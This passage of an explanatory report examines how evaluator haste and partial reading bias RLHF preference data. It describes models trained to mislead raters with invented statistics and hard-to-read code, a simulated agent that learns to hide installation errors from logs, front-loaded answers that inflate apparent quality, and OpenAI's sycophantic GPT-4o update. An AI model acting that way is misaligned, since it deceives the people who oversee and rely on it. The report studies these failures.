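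People who visit a comparison site may be there to test models rather than to get an answer they need. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers a more natural setting. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs a chat app that occasionally shows users two answers to their own message. One comes from the model they are already using and the other from a different model, and the app hides which is which.

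When one answer was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, the longer one won 67% of the time and the shorter one won 20%. Leaving out ties, the longer answer won roughly 77% of the time. This doesn't fit the idea that people with a real question avoid long answers because they have to read them.

But a difference of 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words, which would take an average person more than six minutes to read. A gap that large may mean that one model wrote the whole essay or program and the other wrote an outline. Users would have good reason to prefer the complete version, so 77% overstates the appeal of length for its own sake.

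Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, even after Scale AI controlled for length and formatting in a regression. Scale AI suspects that users take a delay as a sign of careful thought. If so, loading time is another cue that people can judge without reading the answer. Slow models may also give better answers in ways that the regression doesn't capture. In Scale AI's tests, models that reasoned for longer before answering did better on difficult questions, but not on easy ones.

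When Scale AI adjusted model rankings for length, Google's wordy Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st place to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. OpenAI's o3, which often answered in plain text, rose from 9th to 5th after an adjustment for formatting alone. Users had apparently marked it down for the plain text.

Even so, style explains only a small part of how people vote. *chatbot arena analysis*, a post on a personal blog, describes a program that predicts Arena votes from style features alone. Word count was its strongest predictor, but style accounted for only about 4% of the variation in votes. The other 96% includes differences in taste, careless votes and chance, as well as the quality of the answers.

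### Do people like padding?

Longer answers usually say more, so public votes can't separate the effect of length from that of content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate them by experiment. They had GPT-4o answer 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena, lengthen each answer while changing nothing else, and then shorten the lengthened version. The researchers compared the last two versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

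Three people judged each pair. Leaving out ties and three-way splits, about 90 pairs remained, and the judges chose the longer version in 33.7% of them. With so few pairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 44%. That whole range is below half, so these judges disliked padding.

Four reward models trained on the same public collection of preference data judged the same pairs and chose the longer version 60.1% of the time on average. The researchers repeated the test with other features common in chatbots' writing. The table gives the share of pairs in which people and reward models chose the version with more of each feature.

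| Exaggerated feature | Chosen by people | Chosen by reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 34% | 60% |
| Lists | About 90% | 90% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% |
| Agreement with the user | About 50% | Slightly less than people |

A fifth feature was vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. Reward models scored the vaguer version higher about 61% of the time. The researchers judged these pairs themselves because the questions required expertise.

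Averaged over all five features, the correlation between a feature and people's choices was −0.12, while the correlation with a reward model's choices was +0.36. The gap varied by feature. People and reward models disagreed about padding but agreed almost exactly about lists.

The preference for lists therefore starts with people, and a reward model that favours lists reflects it correctly. With padding, the people in the experiment preferred the shorter version, but a chatbot trained with one of these reward models could still become wordier. A wordy chatbot is therefore not good evidence that people like wordiness.

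The training data probably explains the result for jargon. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, evaluators preferred that answer 54% of the time. In the controlled pairs, people chose the version with more jargon only 21% of the time. Technical terms in ordinary answers often come from a model that knows the subject, and evaluators may have been rewarding the knowledge. A reward model trained only on the final choices can easily learn to reward the vocabulary instead. It could learn to reward length in the same way, since ordinary long answers often contain more information.

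AlpacaEval, an automated test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, offers separate evidence that AI judges reward length more than people do. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this by fitting a formula that predicts the judge's choices from the difference in length and other features. It then sets the length difference to zero and calculates how often the model would have won.

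Correcting for length raised the correlation between the test's ranking of models and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's voters also reward length to some extent, so if the AI judge had rewarded it equally, the correction should have lowered the correlation. The increase suggests that the judge rewarded length more than the voters did.

### Why the human studies disagree

On Scale AI's app, people chose the longer answer in most comparisons where one answer was much longer than the other, but evaluators in the controlled experiment rejected the longer answer in two-thirds of pairs. Differences in content probably explain much of this gap. The longer answer on the app usually contained something the shorter one lacked, while the experiment lengthened answers with as little new content as possible.

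The padding in the experiment may also have been unusually bad. In one example, a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise grew to 41 words, including "muscular fortification through resistance training". A reader might reject that sentence for its heavy style and still like a longer answer in plain English, so the experiment is better evidence that people dislike bloated prose than that they dislike length.

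The other likely explanation is that the raters were careful. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited people with approval rates of at least 99% who had also passed Prolific's test for AI tasks. Each rater made a single comparison and had to justify the choice in writing. They earned $1, which paid for four minutes at the study's rate of $15 an hour. The researchers warned that they would not accept careless submissions. Petty and Cacioppo's results suggest that people with this much reason to think will judge the content, and that the same people might be more impressed by length if they were on their fortieth comparison and facing a deadline.

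The experiment therefore provides little evidence about hasty or weak readers. The same is true of the public votes. Of the users in Scale AI's report, 88.6% had attended or were attending college, and only 5.1% had a high school education or less. Scale AI doesn't break down the effect of length by education, and education is only a rough guide to reading skill.

None of these studies varied reading skill, time and length together. Hosking and colleagues varied tone, and their workers were evidently in a hurry, but everyone worked under the same conditions. Kabir and colleagues considered expertise in the topic but not reading ability. Weak or hurried readers plausibly rely more on length. The persuasion experiments support this, but they used essays about exams and the environment, not chatbot answers.

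Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could give evaluators a short reading test, then have them choose between padded and unpadded versions of the same answers, with a tight time limit for half of the strong readers and half of the weak ones. If people use length as a sign of quality, those with the time limit should choose the padded version more often. If the effort of reading matters more, they should choose it less often, especially the weak readers.

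Detecting a rise from 34% in one group to 44% in another would take about 370 independent judgements per group. Four groups would need roughly 1,500 judgements, half as many as de Langis and colleagues collected. At the rate Bharadwaj and colleagues paid, these would cost about $1,500, plus the cost of the reading test. Adding pairs in which the longer answer contains a planted error would also show whether a preference for length leads people to approve mistakes.

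### How wordy are chatbots in 2026?

Chatbots vary greatly in how much they say when a few words would do. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, put 304 short requests to 76 models. Some requests needed only one word or one line of code, and others were so vague that the best reply was a short clarifying question. The researchers wrote the shortest answer to each request that would satisfy a typical user, then counted how many extra characters each model produced.

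When a user asked for the name of the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5-turbo replied with a single word. Gemini 3 Pro also gave Jupiter's mass, its diameter, and the number of Earths that would fit inside it. These details were true, but the user hadn't asked for them.

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy of the 76 models overall, with about 23 extra characters per answer. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was the ninth least wordy, with an average of 87. The wordiest models wrote roughly ten times as much extra text as the most concise ones. Wordiness could also vary within a model depending on the task. GPT-5.2 typically added 21 characters to a one-line piece of code but 190 to its reply to a vague message such as "help".

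Newer models were slightly wordier, but this could easily be due to chance. Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and extra length was 0.21, so date accounts for about 4% of the variation in extra length. The results are nearly a year old and don't cover the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models that Arena added to its rankings during 2026.

Other estimates of growth are much higher. DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that average output length has been growing about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These estimates come from benchmark questions, not conversations, and much of the growth for reasoning models is probably in the working, which users often don't read. The estimates are therefore a poor guide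 to how much text an evaluator sees.

In an experiment by DatologyAI, which prepares training data and has a commercial interest in brevity, much longer answers were only slightly more accurate. The company trained a small model on concise examples and tested it on questions about images. The model scored 69.1% with answers averaging about 30 tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, a model of the same size, scored 70.4% with answers averaging 1,284. An evaluator who took length as a sign of accuracy would have expected a far larger gap.

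The extra text that Borisov and colleagues measured is unlikely to tire anyone. GPT-5.2's 87 characters come to about 15 words, which an average reader reads in four seconds. Long answers are much more demanding for evaluators, and their padding is harder to measure because people first have to agree on what a complete answer needs to include.

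## What does a model learn when its evaluators miss part of its output?

An evaluator who stops reading halfway through an answer still votes on all of it. De Langis and colleagues found that evaluators skip more and more words towards the end of an answer, but the reward model applies their votes to the whole text. Training then makes the chatbot write more answers like the ones evaluators preferred, including the parts they skipped.

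### How evaluators fill in the gaps

Lang and colleagues describe this situation with a mathematical model. The evaluator sees only part of what the AI did, forms a belief about the rest, and estimates how good the whole output is likely to be. The evaluator then usually picks the output with the higher estimate:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(V_B − V_A)))

V_A and V_B are the values the evaluator expects the two outputs to have, and β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the output with the higher expected value. If the evaluator sees and understands everything, V_A and V_B are the true values, and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

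In the bathroom mould example, suppose a safe version of answer A is worth 10 points, a version with the vinegar advice is worth −100, and the short answer B is worth 8. An evaluator reads three sensible paragraphs of A and feels 99% sure that the rest is safe. A then looks worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9 points, so the evaluator leans towards A. At 98% sure, A would look worth only 7.8 points, and the evaluator would lean towards B.

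This evaluator favours a dangerous answer despite having sensible values and a fairly sensible belief. Developers usually train the reward model as though evaluators had seen everything, so it learns to predict how good an output looks to them rather than how good it is.

### A good opening and a poor ending

Suppose an answer's quality is the average of its opening and ending, each scored from 0 to 1. Evaluators read only the opening and assume the ending is equally good. The table shows four answers that a chatbot might learn to write.

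| Answer | Opening | Ending | True quality | Apparent quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| Slightly front-loaded | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Front-loaded | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| Extremely front-loaded | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Evaluators prefer the front-loaded answer, which is worth 0.6 but looks to them like 0.9, over the even answer, which is worth 0.7 and looks like 0.7. Training might not stop there, because each answer further down the table looks better but is worse. A chatbot that learned only from these evaluators would end up giving the answer in the last row.

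The front-loaded answer can win a majority even when most evaluators read everything. Suppose each answer's Bradley–Terry score is ten times the quality the evaluator perceives in it. Evaluators who read everything then choose the even answer over the front-loaded one 73% of the time, while skimmers choose the front-loaded one 88% of the time. The front-loaded answer wins a majority once about 38% of evaluators skim.

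General scepticism about endings doesn't help. If skimmers assume that every unread ending is a mediocre 0.5, they rate the even answer 0.6 and the front-loaded one 0.7, so they still choose the worse answer. To choose correctly, they would have to believe that a better opening signals a much worse ending, which would be an odd belief about most writing. Lang and colleagues show that the problem would disappear if evaluators knew exactly how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but they call this unrealistic.

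A chatbot can sometimes improve the opening of an answer without making the ending worse. The ending may then stay about as good as it was, because skimmers' votes don't reward improving it. The ending is more likely to get worse when something is scarce, such as space in an answer with a length limit. If evaluators also take length as a sign of thoroughness, a long, poor ending could help an answer win. The numbers in the table are invented, so they illustrate an incentive but aren't evidence that the endings of chatbots' answers have become worse.

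### Hiding faults and showing off

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which training on partial observations can go wrong. Both compare the trained AI with the best possible one:

- **Deceptive inflation**: evaluators overestimate the trained AI's outputs by more than they would overestimate the best AI's, and the trained AI looks better to them.
- **Overjustification**: evaluators underestimate the trained AI's outputs by less than they would underestimate the best AI's, but the trained AI is actually worse.

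Front-loading is deceptive inflation, because evaluators overestimate the front-loaded answer by 0.3 and don't overestimate the even answer. "Deceptive" here means only that training favours outputs that give people false beliefs, whether or not the AI intends this.

Overjustification is less intuitive, because informing people is normally good. An answer might have an opening worth 0.5 and an ending worth 0.9. It is worth 0.7 overall, but skimmers, who see only the opening, think it is worth 0.5. The chatbot could rearrange it into an answer worth 0.65 throughout, which skimmers would judge correctly and prefer. This would sacrifice some real quality to make the rest visible. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to plan the next step.

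Their main theorem concerns an AI that looks best to evaluators but isn't the best, in a setting where the best AI doesn't look best. Such an AI must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reasoning is short:

1. Apparent value minus true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate.
2. The trained AI looks better than the best AI but is worse, so its apparent value must exceed its true value by more.
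3. That can happen only if the overestimate is larger, which is deceptive inflation, or the underestimate is smaller, which is overjustification.

To hide the loss, the evaluators' error must also shift in the worse AI's favour by at least as much as true value falls. This is how *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result. In the front-loading example, the error shifts by 0.3 and true value falls by 0.1.

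The theorem assumes that evaluators always see the same part of a given output. Real skimmers stop in different places, and the same person may read to the end one day and not the next. With varied readers, the three steps above still hold for any AI that looks better on average and is worse, but RLHF is not guaranteed to find the AI that looks best on average. The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons and training that finds the optimum. Lang and colleagues model the evaluator as someone who computes expected values with a little random error. They call this model optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad.

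The theorem doesn't establish how often these failures occur. On many easy tasks, the best answer probably also looks best, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

Lang and colleagues simulated two small cases in which an AI agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. In one, the agent can add a command that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never tried. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough, the agent learns to hide errors.

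In the second case, a successful installation produces no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log, which the evaluator would rather not read. An evaluator who is too suspicious of a missing message teaches the agent to produce the long log anyway. In the first case, the agent's behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted, and in the second it almost always did. Telling evaluators to be more suspicious may therefore just replace hidden faults with tedious proof of effort, such as three opening paragraphs on how carefully the answer was checked.

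### Can developers correct for what evaluators missed?

A developer who knew what evaluators believed could treat each vote as a vote for the output they thought they were choosing. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give an example from 2017. Evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from their angle it seemed to be holding it. Their approval still showed that people value grasping, so a developer who knew about the mistake could reward real grasping instead.

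Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four versions of their software simulations, using evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best behaviour in any of them. The corrected method found it in three, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors.

Even a developer who knows exactly what evaluators believe may not be able to infer what they value, because different values can produce identical votes. Evaluators who read only the opening of a response and assume the ending matches it will vote exactly like people who care only about openings. The developer can't learn from their votes, however many there are, whether endings matter. That requires at least some votes from people who read the endings.

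What a model learns therefore depends on how many kinds of fault evaluators notice. Lang and Forré replace beliefs about entire outputs with beliefs about features, such as whether an answer is accurate or safe. They prove that votes can reveal the true values if evaluators' beliefs, taken together, cover all the combinations of features that outputs can have. Evaluators must at least sometimes believe they see each kind of fault. Suppose some answers put dangerous chemical advice in the first sentence, and evaluators recognise the danger there. Their votes then show that people dislike such advice, and a good enough reward model could also penalise it in a fifth paragraph that no one read.

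Lang and Forré also suggest training the reward model only on the text that the evaluator saw, then using it to score complete outputs. For a skimmer, that text might be the first half of each answer. The reward model would no longer learn to credit the ending for a preference based on the opening. A developer would need a record of what each evaluator read, perhaps from mouse tracking like that of de Langis and colleagues.

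This suggestion works only for text the evaluator skipped. An evaluator with low literacy may read the sentence about sodium hypochlorite without understanding it, while a reward model may well understand the same sentence. Developers would then need a second model that misunderstands texts as the evaluator does. Lang and Forré propose instructing a model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and the paper contains no experiments. Li, Liu and colleagues object that such methods need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks.

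### Three minutes for a long story

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested with real evaluators whether training can make wrong outputs more convincing. They trained small language models on two tasks:

- **Questions about a long text.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Evaluators saw the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
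- **Programming.** The model wrote a program to solve a problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

At an average reading speed, a 5,000-token passage takes about 16 minutes to read. An evaluator who has three minutes can read less than a fifth of it, even without reading the model's argument.

The evaluators were better readers than most people. The 35 who judged the question-answering task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Another ten, all students with Python experience, judged the programs. After a training phase, the researchers had dismissed about a quarter of the original readers and half of the programmers for reasons such as cheating or agreeing blindly with the model. Evaluators also had a reason to try, since the reading task paid $3 for a correct judgement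 and $1.50 for a wrong one.

The question-answering model went through RLHF twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers had noticed that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with evaluators' judgements (0.59) almost as strongly as those judgements correlated with one another (0.63).

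RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy in any of the three set-ups, but evaluators approved the outputs more often. The table shows how their judgement changed.

| Set-up | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
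| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first set-up, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, so they would have done better by tossing a coin.

The evaluators kept trying after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading task, as they had before, and spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds compared with 540). Most still made more errors, with error rates rising for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two question-answering set-ups and for 90% in programming.

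The trained models made their mistakes harder to see. Both the original and the trained question-answering models invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsense. One trained model invented plausible economic statistics to support a wrong answer, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained models were also more consistent than the original, which sometimes argued for both answers at once. In programming, the trained model wrote tangled code, which pushed evaluators towards testing it instead of reading it. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

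As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models directly on correctness. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the earlier rise in false positives, rather than further training itself.

All evaluators had the same time limit before and after RLHF, so the experiment doesn't show that haste made them easier to mislead. The researchers also didn't compare strong readers with weak ones, though they suggest that later studies test evaluators of varying ability.

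### The missing stories

The question-answering results are weaker evidence than they appear. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026) had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They inspected the code and found two serious problems.

The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

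Second, the model that answered the questions saw only a fragment of each story, because the code cut the text to at most 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the fragments, and it rated 86–88% of examples as lacking enough information to settle the questions.

A model that answered every remaining question correctly and guessed on the others would be right only about 57% of the time, and the model started at roughly 52%. Its accuracy could therefore rise by only about five percentage points, whatever the evaluators rewarded, so it could learn little except how to argue more persuasively.

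Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used Arena votes, this time giving the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the model give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. (The training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%, and the low start may partly reflect incomplete answers.) The reward also rose, whereas in the original experiment it had risen while accuracy fell slightly.

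This doesn't prove that the missing stories caused the original result. When Chandna and colleagues removed the stories again and kept the new model, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The change of model or the new order of reasons and answers may therefore explain part of the difference. Their claim that the missing information entirely explains the pattern they had reproduced goes further than this test allows. Steady accuracy also wouldn't rule out the original concern that people approve more outputs when accuracy hasn't improved.

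The problem was milder in programming. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article either, so a reward model that isn't given the story imitates realistic supervision. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They stand by their claim that the models learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

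The first part of this defence is somewhat persuasive. Even before RLHF, evaluators who had the passage and three minutes misjudged more than 40% of the outputs, so they did little better than a judge who couldn't see the passage. But the defence doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that had to answer, because a developer who wants correct answers about a document would normally give the model that document.

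The two groups also disagree about whether the paper disclosed the design. Chandna and colleagues say it never mentions these limits. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the answering model's inputs, even though that model saw part of it. Readers could easily have taken both omissions for abbreviations.

### What survives the critique

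Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so no one knows how often people would approve the corrected model's wrong answers. They also didn't repeat the training with the reward model built from similar judgements, or the programming training. One corrected run took eight expensive processors about three days, and their academic budget was limited.

Competent readers with three minutes accepted more wrong answers after RLHF than before, and nothing in the critique suggests that Wen and colleagues miscounted. The doubt is about how far this result applies to ordinary training. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to persuade hurried people when neither it nor its reward model can find out the truth, but weak evidence that this happens when both have the relevant text.

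The programming result seems more reliable, because about two-thirds of the problem descriptions were intact and the reward closely resembled what evaluators did. An 18-point rise in the false positive rate is large, though the limit on program length may have inflated it.

The original and corrected runs fit the theory of Lang and colleagues fairly well. The reward model scored a correct answer no higher than a convincing wrong one when the story was hidden, but a correct answer could earn a higher reward when the story was available. A better test would give the model the full story, train some reward models on votes from people who had three minutes and others on votes from people who had thirty, and compare the results. If haste matters, the three-minute votes should produce a model whose wrong answers are more convincing.

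Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They add that this has already happened in real products, but with feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from feedback from paid raters.

### Thumbs up for flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

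The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but it found that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent data, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

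A simplified example with invented numbers shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and each new signal scores the flattering answer 0.6 higher. If one new signal has 15% of the total weight, the candid answer still wins by 0.85 × 0.3 − 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.165. With three such signals, the new ones have 45% of the weight and the flattering answer wins by 0.105, even though testing each signal separately would reveal no problem.

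OpenAI tested the combined update, partly by giving it to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs up and down, choices between two answers, and how people used the product. The users seemed to like the new version. But these measures depended on much the same kind of judgement as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to please users in training would also please them in the test.

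This episode only partly fits the theory of partial observation. A user can read, understand and enjoy every word of a flattering reply, but when rating it can't yet see how the advice will turn out. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

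OpenAI's account does not suggest that poor reading or haste was to blame, and it gives no figure for how much the thumbs data contributed. The episode shows more clearly how an error in users' judgement can pass from training into testing and go unnoticed in the test results. Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such impressions block a release even when the user tests look good.

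## Can screening, pay and statistical correction fix the data?

A company that distrusts its preference data can choose raters more carefully, change their working conditions, or correct the votes afterwards. These remedies handle random error fairly well but do much less about mistakes that many raters share, because several of them treat agreement or consistency as a sign of quality.

### Choosing better readers

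The obvious first step is a reading test. Suppose a company wants raters who can compare statements from different parts of a text, a Level 3 skill on the OECD's scale. About 42% of adults aged 25 to 64 read at that level or above. If a short test passes 90% of these people and 20% of everyone else, about half of a random group of adults will pass, and 77% of those who pass will read at Level 3 or above. Testing about two applicants per hire would therefore be a large improvement, although nearly a quarter of the new raters would still read below Level 3.

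Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much a reading test improves preference data. Indirect evidence suggests that reading skill helps little when evaluators are short of time. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, most of them good readers, had three minutes per output and misjudged more than 40% of outputs even before the model was trained with RLHF. Weak readers might have done worse, though.

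A useful entry test would resemble the job. It could include a long, fluent answer with a serious mistake in the fifth paragraph. Training can explain the guidelines and show where mistakes are often missed, but a few hours of it are unlikely to raise a reader from Level 1 to Level 3.

Better-qualified raters cost more, but perhaps not much more. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces a September 2025 Guardian report that Google's generalist raters earned $16 an hour and its "super raters" $21, which is 31% more. In the earlier example where 30% of raters guessed, the company needed 2.6 times as many votes to compensate, so paying 31% more would be much cheaper if it ensured careful reading.

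### Getting raters to read to the end

An ordinary attention check hides an item with an obvious answer among the real ones. It catches people who click without reading anything, but someone who reads only the first half of every response will usually pass.

De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each answer. For the mould answer, one could ask what the writer recommends adding to the sodium hypochlorite solution. With four options per question, someone who never reads endings has about one chance in a thousand of guessing five questions correctly. If one task in five includes a question, 25 tasks are enough to identify that person.

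These questions are less effective at detecting low literacy. A rater at Level 1 can probably find the word "vinegar" and still not know why it matters. A better question would ask what could go wrong if someone followed the advice, but it would also test knowledge of chemistry.

A minimum reading time is easier to set up. At 300 words a minute, near the top of the normal range, two 500-word answers take 200 seconds to read, so the software could reject any vote cast sooner. But a rater can spend the 200 seconds in another browser tab, and a rater paid per task has a strong incentive to do so.

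Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but gives raters a reason to work slowly. This is presumably why employers combine it with target times, though a strict target brings back the pressure to rush. No published trial seems to compare hourly and per-task pay for AI raters, so the size of the effect on quality is unknown.

Unpaid waiting complicates the comparison. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66% of data workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid for it. The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour. Adding three unpaid hours would cut the effective wage to about $13.60 an hour, and adding eight would cut it to about $11.75. People who can't predict when the next batch of tasks will arrive may well rush through the current one even if they are paid by the hour.

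### Paying for consistency

To pay a bonus for careful work, a company must be able to recognise it. This is difficult for preferences, because two careful people may like different answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two ways to check a rater's work. The company can have an expert judge a sample of the same pairs of answers and count how often the rater agrees. Or it can slip some pairs into the rater's work twice and count how often the two choices match, which the researchers call self-consistency monitoring.

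In their model, a rater judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. The probability of a match is then

P(match) = (1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how informative the check is. For the expert check, c is high when one answer is clearly better and the rater and expert have similar tastes. For repeated pairs, c depends only on how reliably a careful rater makes the same choice again.

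Suppose careful people, including the expert, choose the better answer 80% of the time, so c is 0.36. A rater who is always careful matches the expert on 68% of pairs, and one who is careful on four pairs out of five matches on 64.4%. Telling these two raters apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 1,900 expert judgements. If careful raters repeat their own choices 95% of the time, the match rates are 95% and 86%, and about 110 repeated pairs are enough.

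Liu and colleagues also estimated how many pairs per rater even the best possible expert check would need on four real datasets. On three of them it would need 100 to 500, even if the expert knew exactly what share of people preferred each answer. The fourth had mostly clear-cut choices and needed far fewer. For someone who rates 1,000 pairs a week, that could mean rechecking several hundred every week. A company with that much expert time available could have the experts do the rating instead.

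The company must then decide how to turn match rates into pay. It could pay a fixed bonus to raters who match on, say, at least 90 of 100 repeated pairs. This is simple, but raters safely above the threshold have no reason to improve, and those near it can lose the whole bonus through bad luck. Raters who dislike that risk will want higher pay. Under a proportional contract, each extra match earns a little more.

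Liu and colleagues prove that proportional pay gets closer than a fixed bonus does to the ideal case, in which the company can see directly how careful each rater is. With proportional pay, the company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of repeated pairs, and no payment rule can improve on that rate. With a fixed bonus, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 to 400 repeated pairs would cut the loss to 25% of its earlier size with proportional pay, but only to about 44% with a fixed bonus.

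These results come from proofs and simulations, not a trial with paid raters, and they depend heavily on the assumption that careless raters guess at random. Under this scheme, someone who always picks the longer answer would earn more than a careful rater who is consistent 95% of the time, while spending only a few seconds on each pair. A bonus for consistency might lead raters to replace random guessing with a simple rule that does more harm. A company could prevent this by also testing raters on pairs in which the longer answer contains a planted mistake.

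### Raters who ask a chatbot

Evaluators can also be quick and fairly consistent by letting a chatbot choose. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said contractors had lost their work for using AI, and one claimed that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor, which supplies such contractors, said it bans the practice and immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. These statements don't show how common the practice is.

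According to Cox, reviewers look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. An internal document forbids them to use detection software, which it calls unreliable, and tells them to judge the overall pattern. Most of these signs appear in written comments, but a vote between two answers is a single click and has no writing style to examine.

Even with written work, researchers mostly rely on impressions to detect AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, a June 2026 survey of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers, found that 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. Of those 44, 64% cited an AI-like writing style and only five had used detection software. Nearly all had expected the problem, and about three-quarters of those who expected it had taken precautions.

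Strict enforcement based on weak evidence will punish honest raters too. If 10% of raters use chatbots, and reviewers catch 80% of them but also wrongly flag 5% of the others, then 36% of the flagged raters are innocent. Such mistakes can be expensive for the worker. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes someone who had earned $20 to $30 comparing AI answers when the platform suspended the account for an unspecified policy violation and paid nothing.

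Raters who only consult a chatbot also change the data. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment from 2025 with 410 annotators, showed some of them labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions made people more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but didn't make them faster. When the researchers used these labels to evaluate models, the models appeared much more accurate than they did against labels from unaided people. A company that hires human raters to avoid the known biases of AI judges could therefore pay more and still get those biases.

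Weak readers have the most to gain from asking a chatbot what an answer means, so a blanket ban on chatbots probably catches some evaluators who were trying to understand the text, as well as those who wanted to avoid reading it.

### Weighting the votes

After the votes are in, a company can give more weight to reliable raters. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene described a standard method in 1979 that estimates reliability without knowing the right answers:

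1. Treat the majority vote on each item as the provisional answer.
2. Estimate how often each rater matches these answers.
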